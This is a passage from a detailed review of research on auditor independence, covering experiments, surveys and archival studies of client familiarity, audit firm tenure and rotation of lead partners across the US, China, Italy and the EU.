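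Agents hoping for future business seemed to behave differently in public. Only 17% endorsed their principal's figure without changes, compared with about half of the other agents, and most of the changes they suggested made the figure more extreme. But the paper reports a p-value below 0.05 for this comparison, while the printed test result corresponds to about 0.09. The finding on private valuations doesn't depend on that test.

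The third experiment varied how close agents were to their principals. Some never met their principal, some sat beside theirs and exchanged only paperwork, and some first chatted for a few minutes about their home towns, hobbies and interests. Moore and colleagues predicted that closer relationships would produce more bias, but the results did not support this. Agents who never met their principal leaned $1.4 million toward the principal's interests on average, compared with $3.5 million for the other agents. A difference that size could be due to chance (p = 0.11). The data are compatible with any effect of contact from zero to almost $5 million, so the experiment doesn't show whether closeness matters.

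The experiments establish that being on one side is enough to change what people believe. That fits identification with the principal, but there are other explanations. Before giving a private estimate, every agent had read the principal's figure and responded to it in public. The figure could have acted as an anchor, pulling the agents' estimates toward it, or the agents could have been staying consistent with what they had already said. Anchoring is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two sides, because the gap remained after Moore and colleagues adjusted for the principals' figures.

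In their first experiment, 139 working auditors judged five difficult accounting cases. Those told that the company had hired them approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those told that they worked for an outside investor. Years of experience made no difference to the answers. The effect of who had hired them was much smaller than among members of the public, although the tasks were too different for a fair comparison. The auditors also had reason to be on guard, because they had recently come from Arthur Andersen and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

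Participants were randomly assigned to their roles, so the roles clearly caused these differences. But the auditors' client was hypothetical, and the agents had known their principals for about an hour at most. Neither group had years of approvals to defend or a colleague whose career might suffer from an honest answer.

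## Experiments and surveys with working auditors

Moore and colleagues told the working auditors in their study little more than who had hired them. Other researchers have given auditors a reason to feel close to a client, such as shared values or a former colleague in charge of its finances, and then asked them to judge its accounts. Researchers have also surveyed auditors about their actual clients.

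### Sharing a client's values

Bauer (2015), in *The Effects of Client Identity Strength and Professional Identity Salience*, tested whether auditors can become attached to a client quickly. He gave experienced auditors a case about a client they had no history with, and led some to identify strongly with the client through shared values and others to identify with it less. The auditors then judged an accounting question on which the client had a preferred answer.

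The auditors who identified more strongly with the client agreed with it more. None of them had a friend at the company or an earlier approval to defend, so the result fits social identity theory better than theories based on liking or commitment. It also suggests that a new lead partner who admires a company could favour it from the first meeting, which replacing the partner every five years would not prevent.

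The effect disappeared when Bauer first reminded the auditors of their professional identity. He distinguished the strength of that identity (how much being an auditor matters to someone) from its salience (how much it is on their mind at the time). In his 2011 thesis, *The Effects of Situated Client Identity and Professional Identity Salience*, he found no sign that auditors with a stronger professional identity agreed with the client less, even after the reminder. Salience seemed to matter more than strength. In the published paper, Bauer also reports that the reminder made auditors more sceptical, and he suggests it as a cheap alternative to rotation.

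The thesis's first experiment used an ambiguous accounting question. In the second, Bauer used an unambiguous question and gave no reminder, and the results did not settle whether strong and weak identifiers differed. Clear rules may prevent bias, or the experiment may have failed to detect it. If identification affects only ambiguous questions, a reviewer who is close to a team would still report a clear breach but would settle borderline cases in the team's favour. That could do harm over time, because the gradual slide that Moore and colleagues describe starts with a borderline case.

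### A former colleague as finance chief

Audit partners sometimes leave to run the finances of a company their firm audits. About a third of the largest US corporations had top executives from their own audit firm in the years before the Enron scandal, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Are CFOs and Auditors Too Cozy?* (2018). The Sarbanes-Oxley Act now bars a firm from auditing a company whose finance chief worked for the firm within the past year. Canada also requires a gap of one year, and the EU and UK require two years.

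Favere-Marchesi and Emby (2018), in *The alumni effect and professional skepticism*, tested whether two years is long enough. They recruited 140 managers from the Big Four accounting firms in the US and Canada, with an average of about seven years' auditing experience. Each imagined being the continuing audit manager for a biotechnology company with goodwill in its accounts. Goodwill is the amount a buyer pays for another business beyond the fair value of its net assets, and the buyer must reduce it if the purchase turns out to be worth less than expected. The finance chief wanted to leave the figure unchanged, and the evidence was mixed.

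Favere-Marchesi and Emby randomly varied what the managers learned about the finance chief.

| The finance chief's background | Managers who agreed with the finance chief |
|---|---|
| Partner at the manager's own firm until two years earlier, who had worked with the manager on this client | 76% (35 of 46) |
| Former partner at another Big Four firm | 48% (23 of 48) |
| No information | 39% |

News reports compared the 76% with 44%, a figure that combines the last two groups. The former partner from another firm is the better comparison, because both finance chiefs had reached the same rank in the profession. That difference is 28 percentage points, though with groups this small, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 47 points.

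The experiment doesn't show that fondness caused the difference. The managers in the first group also knew that the finance chief had trained at their firm and had audited this company, which is a fair reason to give the chief's opinion more weight. Among managers who agreed with the finance chief, those who knew the chief was a former Big Four partner were more confident than those who knew nothing about the chief's background, whichever firm the partner came from. Favere-Marchesi and Emby accept that the finance chief's credibility played a part alongside reduced scepticism.

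Iacone (2018) reported in *Auditor's Move to Client Company Can Erode Independence* that the head of the Center for Audit Quality, an AICPA affiliate, questioned the method and said nobody can measure whether such relationships influence auditors' judgment. That objection is too broad, because random assignment makes it very likely that the finance chief's background changed the answers. However, the colleague was imaginary, and the reason for the change is uncertain.

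An earlier experiment in Australia found no such effect. Martinov‐Bennie, Cohen and Simnett (2011), in *Impact of the CFO's affiliation on auditor independence*, gave 52 audit partners and managers a case in which the client wanted an aggressive accounting treatment. They varied whether the finance chief had been a partner at the auditor's firm and whether the finance chief's earlier work had been in auditing or other services. On average, the auditors gave the client's treatment little support and proposed a significantly larger correction than the client had offered. But with about 26 people on each side of a comparison, the experiment could reliably detect only a large difference, about 0.8 standard deviations or more. The client's position was also aggressive, whereas the evidence on goodwill in the North American case could reasonably support either answer. The two experiments' results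 may therefore differ for the same reason that Bauer's results did.

### Pressure that backfires

According to the psychological theory of motivated reasoning, people lean toward the conclusion they want, but only as far as they can justify it to themselves. This could explain why ambiguity matters. Koch and Salterio (2017) tested both parts of this theory in *The Effects of Auditor Affinity for Client and Perceived Client Pressure* by giving 144 German auditors, each with at least four years' experience of signing audit opinions, a case containing plain errors and difficult judgment calls.

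Koch and Salterio encouraged the auditors to look at the facts from either the client's point of view or their own firm's. According to Smith School of Business' *Auditor's Dilemma*, in one version of the case the client's managers only asked the auditor to consider the corrections in light of merger talks. In another, they said the auditor should waive any further corrections and tied the auditor's reappointment to the merger's success. The researchers also measured each auditor's affinity for the client, using an established attitude scale.

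Auditors with more affinity proposed smaller corrections, as did those who faced the explicit demand. The demand put future business at risk, which is a self-interest threat. The separate effect of affinity is more relevant to familiarity, and Salterio thinks affinity describes the profession better than corruption does. "I've never met an auditor who wants to be bribed," he said, adding that he had met many who identified with client management.

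Koch and Salterio found that auditors who perceived more intense pressure from the client proposed larger corrections. They think these auditors felt that giving in would damage their view of themselves as independent professionals. Auditors with more affinity for the client were also more sensitive to this pressure, so closeness did not simply make them compliant. When Koch and Salterio reanalysed data from a 2003 experiment with American auditors, they again found that those who perceived more pressure were less willing to accept the client's accounting.

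The backlash is harder to interpret than the effect of the explicit demand, because Koch and Salterio chose which auditors received the demand but not how intense each auditor found it. An auditor who had already decided on a large correction might have described the same request as more oppressive. If the backlash is real, a friendly client who never makes a demand may get more leniency than a bullying one.

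### Professional identity as a counterweight

Social pressure from an auditor's own group can also counteract the auditor's bias. In King (2000), *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game*, some participants played managers and others played auditors. The managers won undeserved trust by sending messages that gave no credible evidence of their intentions, but the bias disappeared when auditors belonged to groups that pressured them to follow group norms. King argued that this undercut a 1997 claim by Bazerman and colleagues that repeated dealings with clients make impartial audits impossible. An embedded reviewer who seldom meets other reviewers would have less of this protection, because most of the social pressure would come from the team under review.

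Internal auditors, like controllers inside business units, check the organisation that employs them. In *Organizational identity, professional identity salience and internal auditors' assessments*, Burt and Libby (2021) ran an experiment on whether reminding internal auditors of their profession changes how severely they judge weaknesses in internal controls, the procedures that prevent errors and fraud. Among those reminded, auditors who identified strongly with the organisation judged the weaknesses more severely than those who identified with it less.

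*An Understanding of the Differences between Internal and External Auditors* (Burt, 2014), a thesis that Libby supervised, reports a similar experiment in more detail. Burt asked 83 internal auditors to rate four weaknesses on a seven-point scale. About half imagined finding them at their own employer, and the rest at an unfamiliar company that their employer had just bought. Beforehand, some read the profession's code of ethics and others read an unrelated news article. The table gives the average ratings relative to the overall average, so a negative number means a more lenient judgment.

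| Company under review | After the news article | After the code of ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Own employer | −0.27 | +0.33 |
| Newly acquired company | +0.03 | −0.08 |

After the news article, auditors were 0.30 points more lenient toward their own employer than toward the other company. Burt treats this as some evidence of bias, but his test counted each auditor's four ratings as separate observations, which overstates the certainty. If each auditor counts once, the gap is about 1.2 times its standard error, and chance could easily produce it. A reminder of the code of ethics made auditors judge their own employer 0.60 points more severely, about 2.9 times the standard error. The evidence for this effect is stronger than the evidence for the bias the reminder was meant to correct.

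One reason may be that Burt hardly changed how attached the auditors felt. Auditors reviewing their own employer rated their overlap with the company at an average of 4.6 on a seven-point scale, and the others averaged 4.3. Earlier research was also divided. Burt cites a field study by Bedard and Graham in which internal auditors typically rated weaknesses as less severe than they should have, and an experiment by Stefaniak and colleagues that found no overall difference between internal and external auditors.

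Burt suggests that the reminder may also have made internal auditors too cautious. Burt gave the same weaknesses to 34 external auditors, whose average rating was close to zero on the table's scale. Internal auditors who had read the code were harsher on their own employer than these outsiders were. The weaknesses had no correct rating, so the experiment can't show whether the reminder made the judgments more accurate. It also took place in one online session, so it doesn't show whether the effect of something like an annual ethics course would last until a decision months later.

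In a separate experiment, Burt found a possible advantage of being an insider. He asked office workers whether they would mention control weaknesses in an interview with an auditor. They said they were more likely to tell an internal auditor than an external one, especially about severe weaknesses. Some said they would tell an insider in order to protect the company, and others said they would keep quiet in front of an outsider for the same reason. In terms of DeAngelo's formula, an insider may detect more serious problems because colleagues volunteer them, although Burt measured only what people said they would do.

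### The limits of invented clients

These experiments show that information about who a client is can influence even trained, experienced auditors, but they can't show how large the influence is in practice. Salterio expects more identification when real money is at stake, but real auditors also face lawsuits, inspections and a second partner who reviews the file, all of which could reduce the bias. Participants also know how an independent auditor ought to answer, and some may give that answer even if they would act differently on a real audit.

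More importantly for familiarity, the auditors only read about the relationships. Reading that the finance chief is an old colleague can't reproduce years of working and having lunch together, or the knowledge of how often that colleague has been wrong. A real friendship could have a larger effect than the one in the experiment, or a smaller one if the auditor knows the friend's faults.

### Auditors who identify with real clients

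Bamber and Iyer (2007), in *Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity*, surveyed 252 practising auditors and developed a measure of how strongly each identified with a client. Auditors did identify with their clients, and those who identified more strongly were more likely to give way to the client's preferred position. More experienced auditors were less likely to give way, as were those who identified more with their profession. A later survey by Svanberg and Öhman found the same link between identifying with clients and giving way at firms outside the Big Four.

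The finding about professional identification conflicts with Bauer's thesis, in which strength of professional identity made no detectable difference. The survey result may reflect other differences between the auditors, such as working for a stricter firm. The result for experience doesn't mean that long relationships are harmless, because an auditor with 20 years' experience can be in the first year with a client. Auditors who often give way may also leave the profession earlier.

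A survey also can't establish that identification makes auditors give way. Clients with sensible accounting are easier both to identify with and to agree with, and years of agreeing with a client may make an auditor feel close to it. Bauer's experiment makes it more believable that identification leads to agreement, since he changed identification and agreement followed. The two studies together are stronger evidence than either is alone, at least for ambiguous questions.

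Some managers may also influence auditors by how they lead. Svanberg, Öhman and Neidermeyer (2017), in *The relationship between transformational client leadership and auditor objectivity*, surveyed 198 practising auditors in Sweden. Auditors were less objective when they saw a client's leaders as more transformational, meaning that they motivated people through an inspiring vision and personal attention. Identification with the client explained only part of this link. The rest might come from liking or trusting the leader. Changing the reviewer would interrupt that, but an inspiring leader could soon win over the replacement too.

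### Trust and scepticism in the same relationship

In *Trust and Professional Skepticism in the Relationship between Auditors and Clients*, Aschauer, Fink and colleagues (2017) found that managers gave higher scepticism ratings to auditors who trusted them more, contrary to regulators' fear that trust erodes scepticism. They surveyed 233 pairs in Germany, each consisting of an auditor and a senior manager at one of the auditor's clients. The auditor rated the manager's integrity and goodwill, and the manager rated the auditor's scepticism on statements such as whether the auditor frequently questions things. After allowing for factors such as age, firm size and length of relationship, a one standard deviation increase in trust went with scepticism ratings about a quarter of a standard deviation higher.

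They offer three explanations. Auditors who notice that they trust a client may check more carefully to compensate. Clients may disclose more in a trusting relationship, which gives the auditor better questions to ask. And trust may reduce conflict, leaving more time for the audit. In interviews before the survey, one auditor said that "when you like someone, it is easier to say that something is wrong". That contradicts the usual assumption that liking a client makes auditors reluctant to object. However, one client's finance chief described an auditor who had grown stale and lost scepticism.

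However, the published figures are inconsistent. In the table of simple correlations, scepticism is almost unrelated to trust (−0.09) and positively related to the auditor's confidence in the manager's competence (0.28). The regression, which allows for the other factors, shows a positive link to trust and almost none to confidence. The other factors are too weakly related to trust to explain the difference. The labels for trust and confidence may be swapped in one of the tables. If the error is in the regression table, the main finding is about auditors who think the manager is competent, and it provides little evidence about trust.

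The scepticism ratings are also a weak test of whether trust softens auditors' judgment. The rated statements included that the auditor has self-confidence and finds learning exciting, and an auditor could score well on both while missing a fraud. A manager who gets on well with an auditor may rate the auditor highly on everything. Managers also see the questions an auditor asks, but not the problems the auditor decides to ignore.

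Trust and identification may also have different effects. An auditor can believe a manager is honest without identifying with the company. Aschauer and colleagues suggest that Bamber and Iyer's measure of identification may capture excessive closeness, in which auditors adopt the client's outlook in place of their own. They also report that experiments have had conflicting results when they tried to create trust by describing a satisfactory past relationship. Beaulieu found that such descriptions lowered auditors' estimates of risk, while Kerler and Killough found that auditors stayed sceptical.

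In the German survey, auditors had worked with their clients for just over eight years on average, and those with longer relationships did not receive significantly lower scepticism ratings. Ten more years with the same partner was associated with a rating 0.09 standard deviations higher, with a plausible range from 0.18 lower to 0.36 higher. A large fall in visible scepticism is therefore unlikely among the pairs who took part. But only about 15% of the auditors who received a questionnaire were in a matched pair, and relationships in which one side had betrayed the other's trust had probably ended before the survey. Aschauer and colleagues nevertheless recommend that regulators avoid mandatory rotation and have outsiders review auditors' work instead.

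## Audit records: how quality changes as an audit firm stays

Surveys depend on what auditors and managers are willing to say about each other. Company accounts and audit files can show what happened in thousands of real audits, including many where the same firm had stayed for decades.

Researchers typically pool data on many companies over many years. For each company and year, they record how long the audit firm has served and a measure of quality, such as discretionary accruals or whether the company later had to restate its accounts. They then estimate how quality differs between short and long relationships, adjusting for factors such as the company's size, debts and profits.

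### Weaker audits in the first years

Most of these studies found that audits were worse when the firm was newer to the client, the opposite of what regulators feared. Singer and Zhang (2018), in *Auditor Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery*, review research that links short tenure to more restatements, more fraudulent reporting and fewer warnings before a bankruptcy. *The Effects of Auditor Tenure on Fraud and Its Detection* cites a 2014 review by DeFond and Zhang that reached the same overall conclusion. Investors seem to have agreed, since between 2011 and 2013 share prices tended to fall on news that made mandatory audit firm rotation more likely in the US and to rise on news that made it less likely.

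One exception among the studies that Singer and Zhang review found lower audit quality in both the early and late years of a relationship, though only before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Another found that companies with long-serving auditors set aside less for bad debts, which makes profits look better.

Early audits could be weak because new auditors don't yet know the business, or the pattern could come from selection bias. Companies with aggressive accounting change auditors more often, so their bad accounts are more likely to fall in an auditor's early years and make short tenure look worse.

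### One firm's own quality reviews

Bell, Causholli and Knechel (2015), in *Audit Firm Tenure, Non-Audit Services, and Internal Assessments of Audit Quality*, studied the auditors' work instead of the clients' accounts, using a Big Four firm's internal reviews of 265 of its US audits. In such reviews, reviewers check whether the auditors gathered enough suitable evidence and whether their procedures met professional standards. Accruals may be a poor guide to either. The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, reported no direct statistical relationship between the size of an abnormal accrual and the chance that its inspectors would detect an audit failure.

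First-year audits received lower ratings. Quality improved soon afterwards and then declined when tenure became very long, roughly as García-Blandón and Argilés-Bosch's theory predicts. However, the decline came entirely from audits of private companies. According to a summary by the University of Kentucky, where Causholli worked, the quality of these audits rose quickly after the first year and eventually fell back to about its first-year level. For public companies, quality rose slowly throughout and was not significantly higher than in the first year until the firm had stayed for more than 13 years.

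Higher fees for services other than auditing were also associated with better audits of public companies and worse audits of private ones. Bell and colleagues think market and regulatory pressure kept auditors of public companies careful, even before Sarbanes-Oxley took effect. If so, a long relationship does more harm when fewer outsiders will examine the audit.

The decline in audit quality at private companies is the best evidence of a familiarity threat in these records, but it is not strong. Dividing 265 audits by type of client and length of relationship leaves few in each group. The reviewers also worked for the firm under review. The private companies that kept one auditor for decades may have been those whose owners had always preferred an undemanding audit.

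The same data bear on the self-interest threat. The firm charged less for first-year audits but put more effort into them, so it earned less per hour than in later years. Barua and colleagues objected that earlier findings of a first-year discount overlooked fees paid to a second auditor. That objection fits this case less well, because a firm that had done only part of the year's work should have recorded fewer hours, not more. The audits became more profitable after the first year, as DeAngelo's quasi-rent argument predicts, which gives the firm a growing reason to keep the client. Yet audit quality at public companies also rose, so the extra profit did not visibly make the firm more lenient there.

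### How long misstatements last

Singer and Zhang tried to avoid the problem of bad accounts causing short relationships. They took 3,465 misstatements that US-listed companies later corrected, and counted the audit firm's tenure only up to the year each misstatement began, so the misstatement could not have shortened the tenure they measured. They then counted how many annual reports in a row contained the misstatement, reasoning that a better auditor would stop it sooner. If only quarterly figures were wrong, the count was zero.

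Misstatements affected an average of 0.92 annual reports when the audit firm had served three years or less, and 1.49 when it had served 11 years or more. Much of that gap reflects differences between the companies. After Singer and Zhang allowed for size, losses and other factors, the gap was roughly a third of an annual report. Misstatements lasted about 2% longer for each additional year the audit firm stayed, up to ten years, and then the increase stopped. The pattern was about half as strong after Sarbanes-Oxley as before. If it is real, most of the harm occurs before the EU's ten-year limit takes effect.

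Singer and Zhang also used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which forced its clients to find new auditors in 2002 regardless of the state of their accounts. They compared 87 former Andersen clients, whose misstatements had begun in 2000 or 2001, with 868 similar companies that had misstatements from the same period but kept another large audit firm. The former Andersen clients' misstatements lasted for an average of 2.98 annual reports, compared with 3.43 for the other companies. The difference was smaller for companies that seemed likely to have followed their old Andersen team to its new employer.

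This is better evidence of a benefit from changing auditors than the comparison by tenure. It supports the idea that a fresh look helps, but it doesn't show that Andersen's auditors had grown fond of their clients or trusted them too much. The new auditors also had unusual reason to be careful with anything Andersen had approved. Singer and Zhang tested for this caution by checking whether the advantage was larger at clients of the Andersen offices involved in the best-known scandals. It was somewhat larger, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only about 16% of the 87 companies had used those offices, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

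Another weakness of the main comparison is that Singer and Zhang excluded 2,318 misstatements, about a quarter of their starting sample, because the company changed auditors before the misstatement ended. A long misstatement is more likely than a short one to span a change of auditor. If audit relationships also end more often in their early years, the exclusion would remove many long misstatements from the short-tenure group and few from the long-tenure group. That alone could make misstatements appear to lengthen with tenure, mainly in the early years.

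Singer and Zhang acknowledge that their data don't show whether the auditor, the company or a regulator found each misstatement, and that companies with long and short auditor relationships may differ in ways they did not measure. The differences they did measure were large. Of the companies with long-serving auditors, 41% were making losses, compared with 63% of those with new auditors. 83% of companies with long-serving auditors used one of the biggest audit firms, compared with 48% of those with new auditors.

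### How selection creates a false trend

An invented example shows how much such differences can matter. Suppose 200 companies hire new auditors in the same year, and no auditor gets better or worse over time. Half the companies are well run, have a serious error in their published accounts 5% of the time, and keep their auditor for ten years. The other half are badly run, have a serious error 15% of the time, and part with their auditor after three years.

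| Share of accounts with a serious error | Years 1–3 | Years 4–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Well-run companies | 5% | 5% |
| Badly run companies | 15% | No longer clients |
| All companies still with their auditor | 10% | 5% |

When old audit relationships are compared with new ones, the error rate halves after the third year because the bad clients have left. Readers may mistake this for auditors learning on the job. The bad clients also become first-year clients of other firms, which makes new relationships look even worse.

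Selection can also hide real softening. Suppose the auditors of the well-run companies grow lenient, and the error rate there is 8% instead of 5% from the fourth year on. The overall rate still falls from 10% to 8%, although audit quality has fallen in every relationship that lasted. Comparing each company only with itself correctly shows no change in the first case and an increase of three percentage points in the second.

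Zhou, Weber and Wen (2024), in *Selection bias in audit firm tenure research*, made this kind of comparison with real companies. They first looked at client and auditor pairs at the start of their relationships, and found that those that would last already differed from those that would not. These differences were of several kinds, were related to the usual measures of audit quality, and predicted how long the relationship would last. Tenure can't have caused them, since the relationships had only just begun.

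Zhou and colleagues then re-examined the standard models with what statisticians call fixed effects for each pair. In simplified form, the model becomes

quality in a given year = the pair's own baseline + b × tenure + other factors,

where b is the change in quality with each further year. The earlier studies in effect gave every pair the same baseline, so a permanent difference between good and bad clients could end up in b. With a separate baseline for each pair, a company that always has excellent accounts no longer makes long tenure look good. Only a change during the relationship counts.

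Once they had done this, Zhou and colleagues found no evidence that audit quality changed with tenure. They concluded that selection bias probably explains the association that earlier studies reported. Their result weakens a common argument against rotation as much as the argument for it, because they found neither the supposed improvement after the early years nor a decline.

When researchers compare the same audit firm and client across years, each further year of tenure is also a later calendar year, in which accounting rules, inspections and the company itself may have changed. If audits everywhere were improving while auditors' judgment was softening with tenure, the two trends could cancel out. Researchers can adjust for the calendar year, but a steady effect of tenure is then very hard to separate from a steady trend across all audits.

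Cheynel and Zhou (2024), using a different method in *Auditor Tenure and Misreporting*, found a larger role for auditors' learning. They built a mathematical model of competing audit firms and of clients who decide each year whether to misstate their accounts and whether to keep their auditor, then estimated it from data. In their results, longer tenure makes an audit cheaper to produce, which raises its quality and lowers the fee. Clients are then less likely to misstate and more likely to stay. Tenure itself would therefore improve the accounts in long relationships, but this result depends on how well the model describes the market. Zhou, Weber and Wen needed fewer assumptions about why companies and auditors stay together, so their result is the safer guide to the average effect.

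### Forced changes of audit firm

Compulsory changes avoid much of this selection bias. Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms since 1975, longer than any other large economy. In the period most researchers have studied, an audit firm served three-year terms, up to a maximum of nine years.

The Italian results are mixed. One study that Singer and Zhang describe found more abnormal accruals in the first three years after a forced change than later in the relationship, which suggests that newly appointed firms did worse. A second found that auditors became more conservative in the last three years before they had to leave. This fits the prediction that collusion weakens as a known departure approaches, though auditors may also be more careful because a successor will read their files. *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule* found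 no added benefit from changing the firm after accounting for changes of individual partners.

A more recent study by Mazza and colleagues, published online in 2025 and in print in 2026, points to a drawback of rotating both partners and firms. EUTRUST's *When Auditor Rotation Creates a Short Horizon* summarises it. In Italy, a partner must leave a client after seven years and the firm must leave after nine, so a partner who takes over in the eighth year has only two years left. Clients whose partners had such short horizons tended to get lower-quality audits. Mazza and colleagues argue that these partners have little reason to put effort into learning the client's business. Their finding is hard to reconcile with the greater conservatism in firms' final terms, since many short-horizon partners would be serving in those same years. At the least, a fixed departure date doesn't reliably make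 an auditor stricter.

Evidence from the rest of the EU is still accumulating, because legislators phased in the ten-year limit they adopted in 2014. Audit firms that had already served a client for 20 years or more could stay until 2020, and those with 11 to 19 years until 2023. *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations* (Federsel, 2024) covers 6,103 annual audit reports on non-financial companies in 29 European countries between 2018 and 2022. Since the reforms, these reports have had to describe "key audit matters", the issues the auditor considered most significant, such as the value of goodwill or the timing of sales.

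Federsel found that the list of key audit matters changed considerably in a new audit firm's first year, whether or not the law had required the switch, and then settled down again. A new partner from the same firm changed it only slightly. New firms therefore do look at different things, though the new list isn't necessarily better. Audit firms have their own standard methods and favourite topics, and Federsel attributes the result partly to getting away from the previous firm's. His data don't show whether the new firms found problems that the old ones had missed or excused.

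### Limits of the null result

Zhou and colleagues' finding makes it unlikely that the average audit firm becomes much more lenient or much more effective each year in a way that the usual measures would show. Both could still happen at once and cancel out, as with the invented reviewer who detects more problems over the years but reports a smaller share of them.

A minority of relationships can also go badly wrong without showing up in an average. The decline Bell and colleagues saw at private companies may be an example, and research based on public companies' accounts and restatements would miss it. Weak measures can produce a null result too, because auditors' conduct could change with little effect on abnormal accruals.

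An audit firm's tenure is a weak measure of how well any two people know each other, and this is the greatest limitation of using it to study familiarity. It is better suited to testing causes that belong to the firm, such as the fees it could lose and the earlier opinions it has to defend. Under current American rules, a firm that has audited a company for 20 years will have had at least four lead partners on the audit, and the latest may have met the finance director only a few months ago.

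## Audit records: what happens when the lead partner must change

The lead partner usually knows a client's managers better than anyone else at the audit firm. When a rotation rule forces that partner off the audit, the firm normally keeps the client, so its interests and methods stay the same. If the audit gets better or worse at that point, the change of partner is the more likely cause, either because the new partner takes a fresh look or because a close relationship has ended.

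The rule also sets the date, so a partner who leaves at the limit isn't leaving because of a quarrel or a bad set of accounts. But Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, found that 38% of lead partner changes within US audit firms came before the five-year limit. When retirement, promotion or a move couldn't explain the change, it was more likely to follow a restatement or a critical inspection. A partner can also lose a client for being too strict. The paper cites Arthur Andersen's removal of Carl Bass from Enron and KPMG's removal of Ronald Safran from Xerox as possible examples. If firms replace their weakest partners early, those who stay will look better than average, and if clients get rid of strict partners, those who stay will look more lenient. Either would distort a plain comparison of short and long tenure.

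Forced changes are also an imperfect test. Only partners who were not removed earlier reach the limit, and the audit firm knows the date of the change years ahead, so it can choose and prepare a successor.

### China: more corrections before and after the change

Chinese records allow an unusually direct test because they show auditors' corrections. Audit firms in China report each client's annual profit before and after the audit to the Ministry of Finance, and the difference is what the auditor got the client to change. *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) used these figures for listed companies from 2006 to 2010. It found that corrections were significantly more frequent in a departing partner's last year before a forced change and in the successor's first year.

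The successor's extra corrections fit the idea of a fresh look. ACCA (2018), a professional body for accountants, reported no sign that new partners were reversing their predecessors' final corrections, so the first-year increase did not simply reflect disagreement between the two partners.

The last-year increase is harder to explain by a loss of affection, because by then the partner has known the client's managers for longer than ever and has no new reason to like them less. If fondness or trust caused leniency, the last year should be the most lenient. Biswas, Carey and Fu (2025), in *Do Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure Influence Accruals Quality*, explain the increase as departing partners' attempt to avoid embarrassment if the next partner finds errors in the file. If this explanation is right, partners in the middle years either knew about some errors and let them pass, or could have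 found them with more effort.

Partners may still have grown fond of a client and gone easy on it until fear of a successor outweighed the fondness. Zhang, who co-wrote the study, told ACCA that the evidence suggests long relationships may undermine audit quality. The data support a narrower conclusion, that audits improve when a change is near, because corrections rose just when the relationships were at their longest.

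Tirole's collusion theory makes the same prediction. Inspections could also be responsible. Winn (2014), in *Partner Rotation and PCAOB Inspections*, notes that the Ministry of Finance uses the profit figures to decide which audits to inspect. Partners who expect inspectors to look closely at the years around a change may be preparing for the inspectors rather than for a colleague.

### Partners who come back

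An outgoing partner probably fears a successor less when the successor is a friend or expects to hand the client back. CUHK Business School warns that close ties between incoming and outgoing partners raise questions about how well rotation works in China. Partners there have to stay away for only two years, and Winn cites an estimate that up to 46.4% of former partners return to their old clients.

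*Audit partner tenure management and audit opinions* (2025) found that a considerable number of Chinese partners leave voluntarily in their fourth year, before the rule requires it, and return one year later. These partners were significantly less likely to issue a modified opinion (anything other than a clean report) in their last year before leaving and their first two years back, even though the quality of their clients' reporting had declined in those periods. The partners who stood in for them did not produce better audits, unlike the successors in Lennox and colleagues' study.

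So audits were stricter when the rule was about to force the partner out, and more lenient when the partner was about to leave but would soon return. This is some of the clearest evidence of favourable treatment within a continuing relationship, but the motive is uncertain. The returning partners may have liked the client's managers or wanted to keep a valuable account. They also chose to leave early, perhaps for the sake of clients they already treated leniently.

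### Less effort in the last year

A departing partner might also lose interest in the client. In 2012 testimony, Harvey Pitt, a former SEC chairman, described the cynical view that new partners don't know where the problems are, while partners in their last year or two know but don't care.

To test how auditors behave in their last year with a client, Winn ran an experiment with 98 American auditors, most of them partners or senior managers. Each imagined having two current clients and a third to take on later, and divided their time among the three. Winn randomly varied whether the auditor had to leave one of the current clients after that year, and whether the regulator was likely to inspect that client's audit.

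Auditors planned less work for a client they were about to leave, and appeared to move the time to their next client. A high risk of inspection roughly cancelled out this reduction. Within the audit of the client they were leaving, they planned more time for documentation and less for reviewing the accounts and talking to managers. They seem to have been preparing the file for its next reader, which would not necessarily help them find more errors.

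Once the auditors knew about an error, an approaching departure had no detectable effect on the size of the correction they proposed. In DeAngelo's terms, leaving soon reduced effort, and so probably detection, but did not change reporting. Few participants seemed aware of this pattern, since on average they said departing partners would work slightly harder.

The experiment contradicts the Chinese records less than it seems to. The clients were imaginary, so the auditors had no friendships with them and owed them no favours. With about 49 people on each side of the comparison, Winn could easily have missed a modest difference in proposed corrections.

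### The United States: no clear decline within five years

The names of US lead partners were confidential until 2017, but Gipper and colleagues obtained those for 2008 to 2014 from the audit regulator. Their data cover more than 3,300 clients of the six largest audit firms. Together, these clients made up about 85% of the US stock market by value. CPA Practice Advisor's *Should U.S. Broaden Mandate on Auditor Rotation?* (2020) reports 2,385 mandatory changes of lead partner.

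Gipper and colleagues compared each client with itself over time, as Zhou and colleagues did for audit firms. But Gipper's team could much more easily distinguish the effect of tenure from a general trend in auditing, because a partner's tenure returns to one year after every change while a trend continues.

The study covered the size of accruals, restatements, warnings about weak internal controls, and findings from inspections by the regulator and by the audit firms themselves. On average, none of these showed that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed. The estimated change in accruals was about 0.02% of a company's assets per year, and the study could have detected a change of 0.07%. Companies announced more restatements in the first two years after a new partner took over, which suggests that new partners uncover old errors, but there was little other evidence that they bring a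 fresh perspective.

One result suggests that a partner's judgment softens over time. When Gipper and colleagues counted only major findings from the firms' own inspections, the chance of such a finding rose by 0.8 percentage points with each year of the partner's tenure, or about three points between the first year and the fifth. The average rate was 8.8%. The result could be due to chance (p = 0.093), only about a tenth of the audits had such an inspection, and Gipper and colleagues hesitate to read much into it. But internal inspections examine the auditor's work directly, so the result is a reason to keep the question open.

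### Hours, fees and "shadowing"

A change of partner affects how the audit firm works even when it doesn't affect the measures of quality.

| | New partner's first year | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Audit fee | Falls | Rises steadily |
| Total audit hours | Jump, and stay high in the second year | Decline |
| Lead partner's own hours | Rise | Drop in the fourth year and further in the fifth |
| Hours of all partners combined | High | Lower, then high again in the fifth year |

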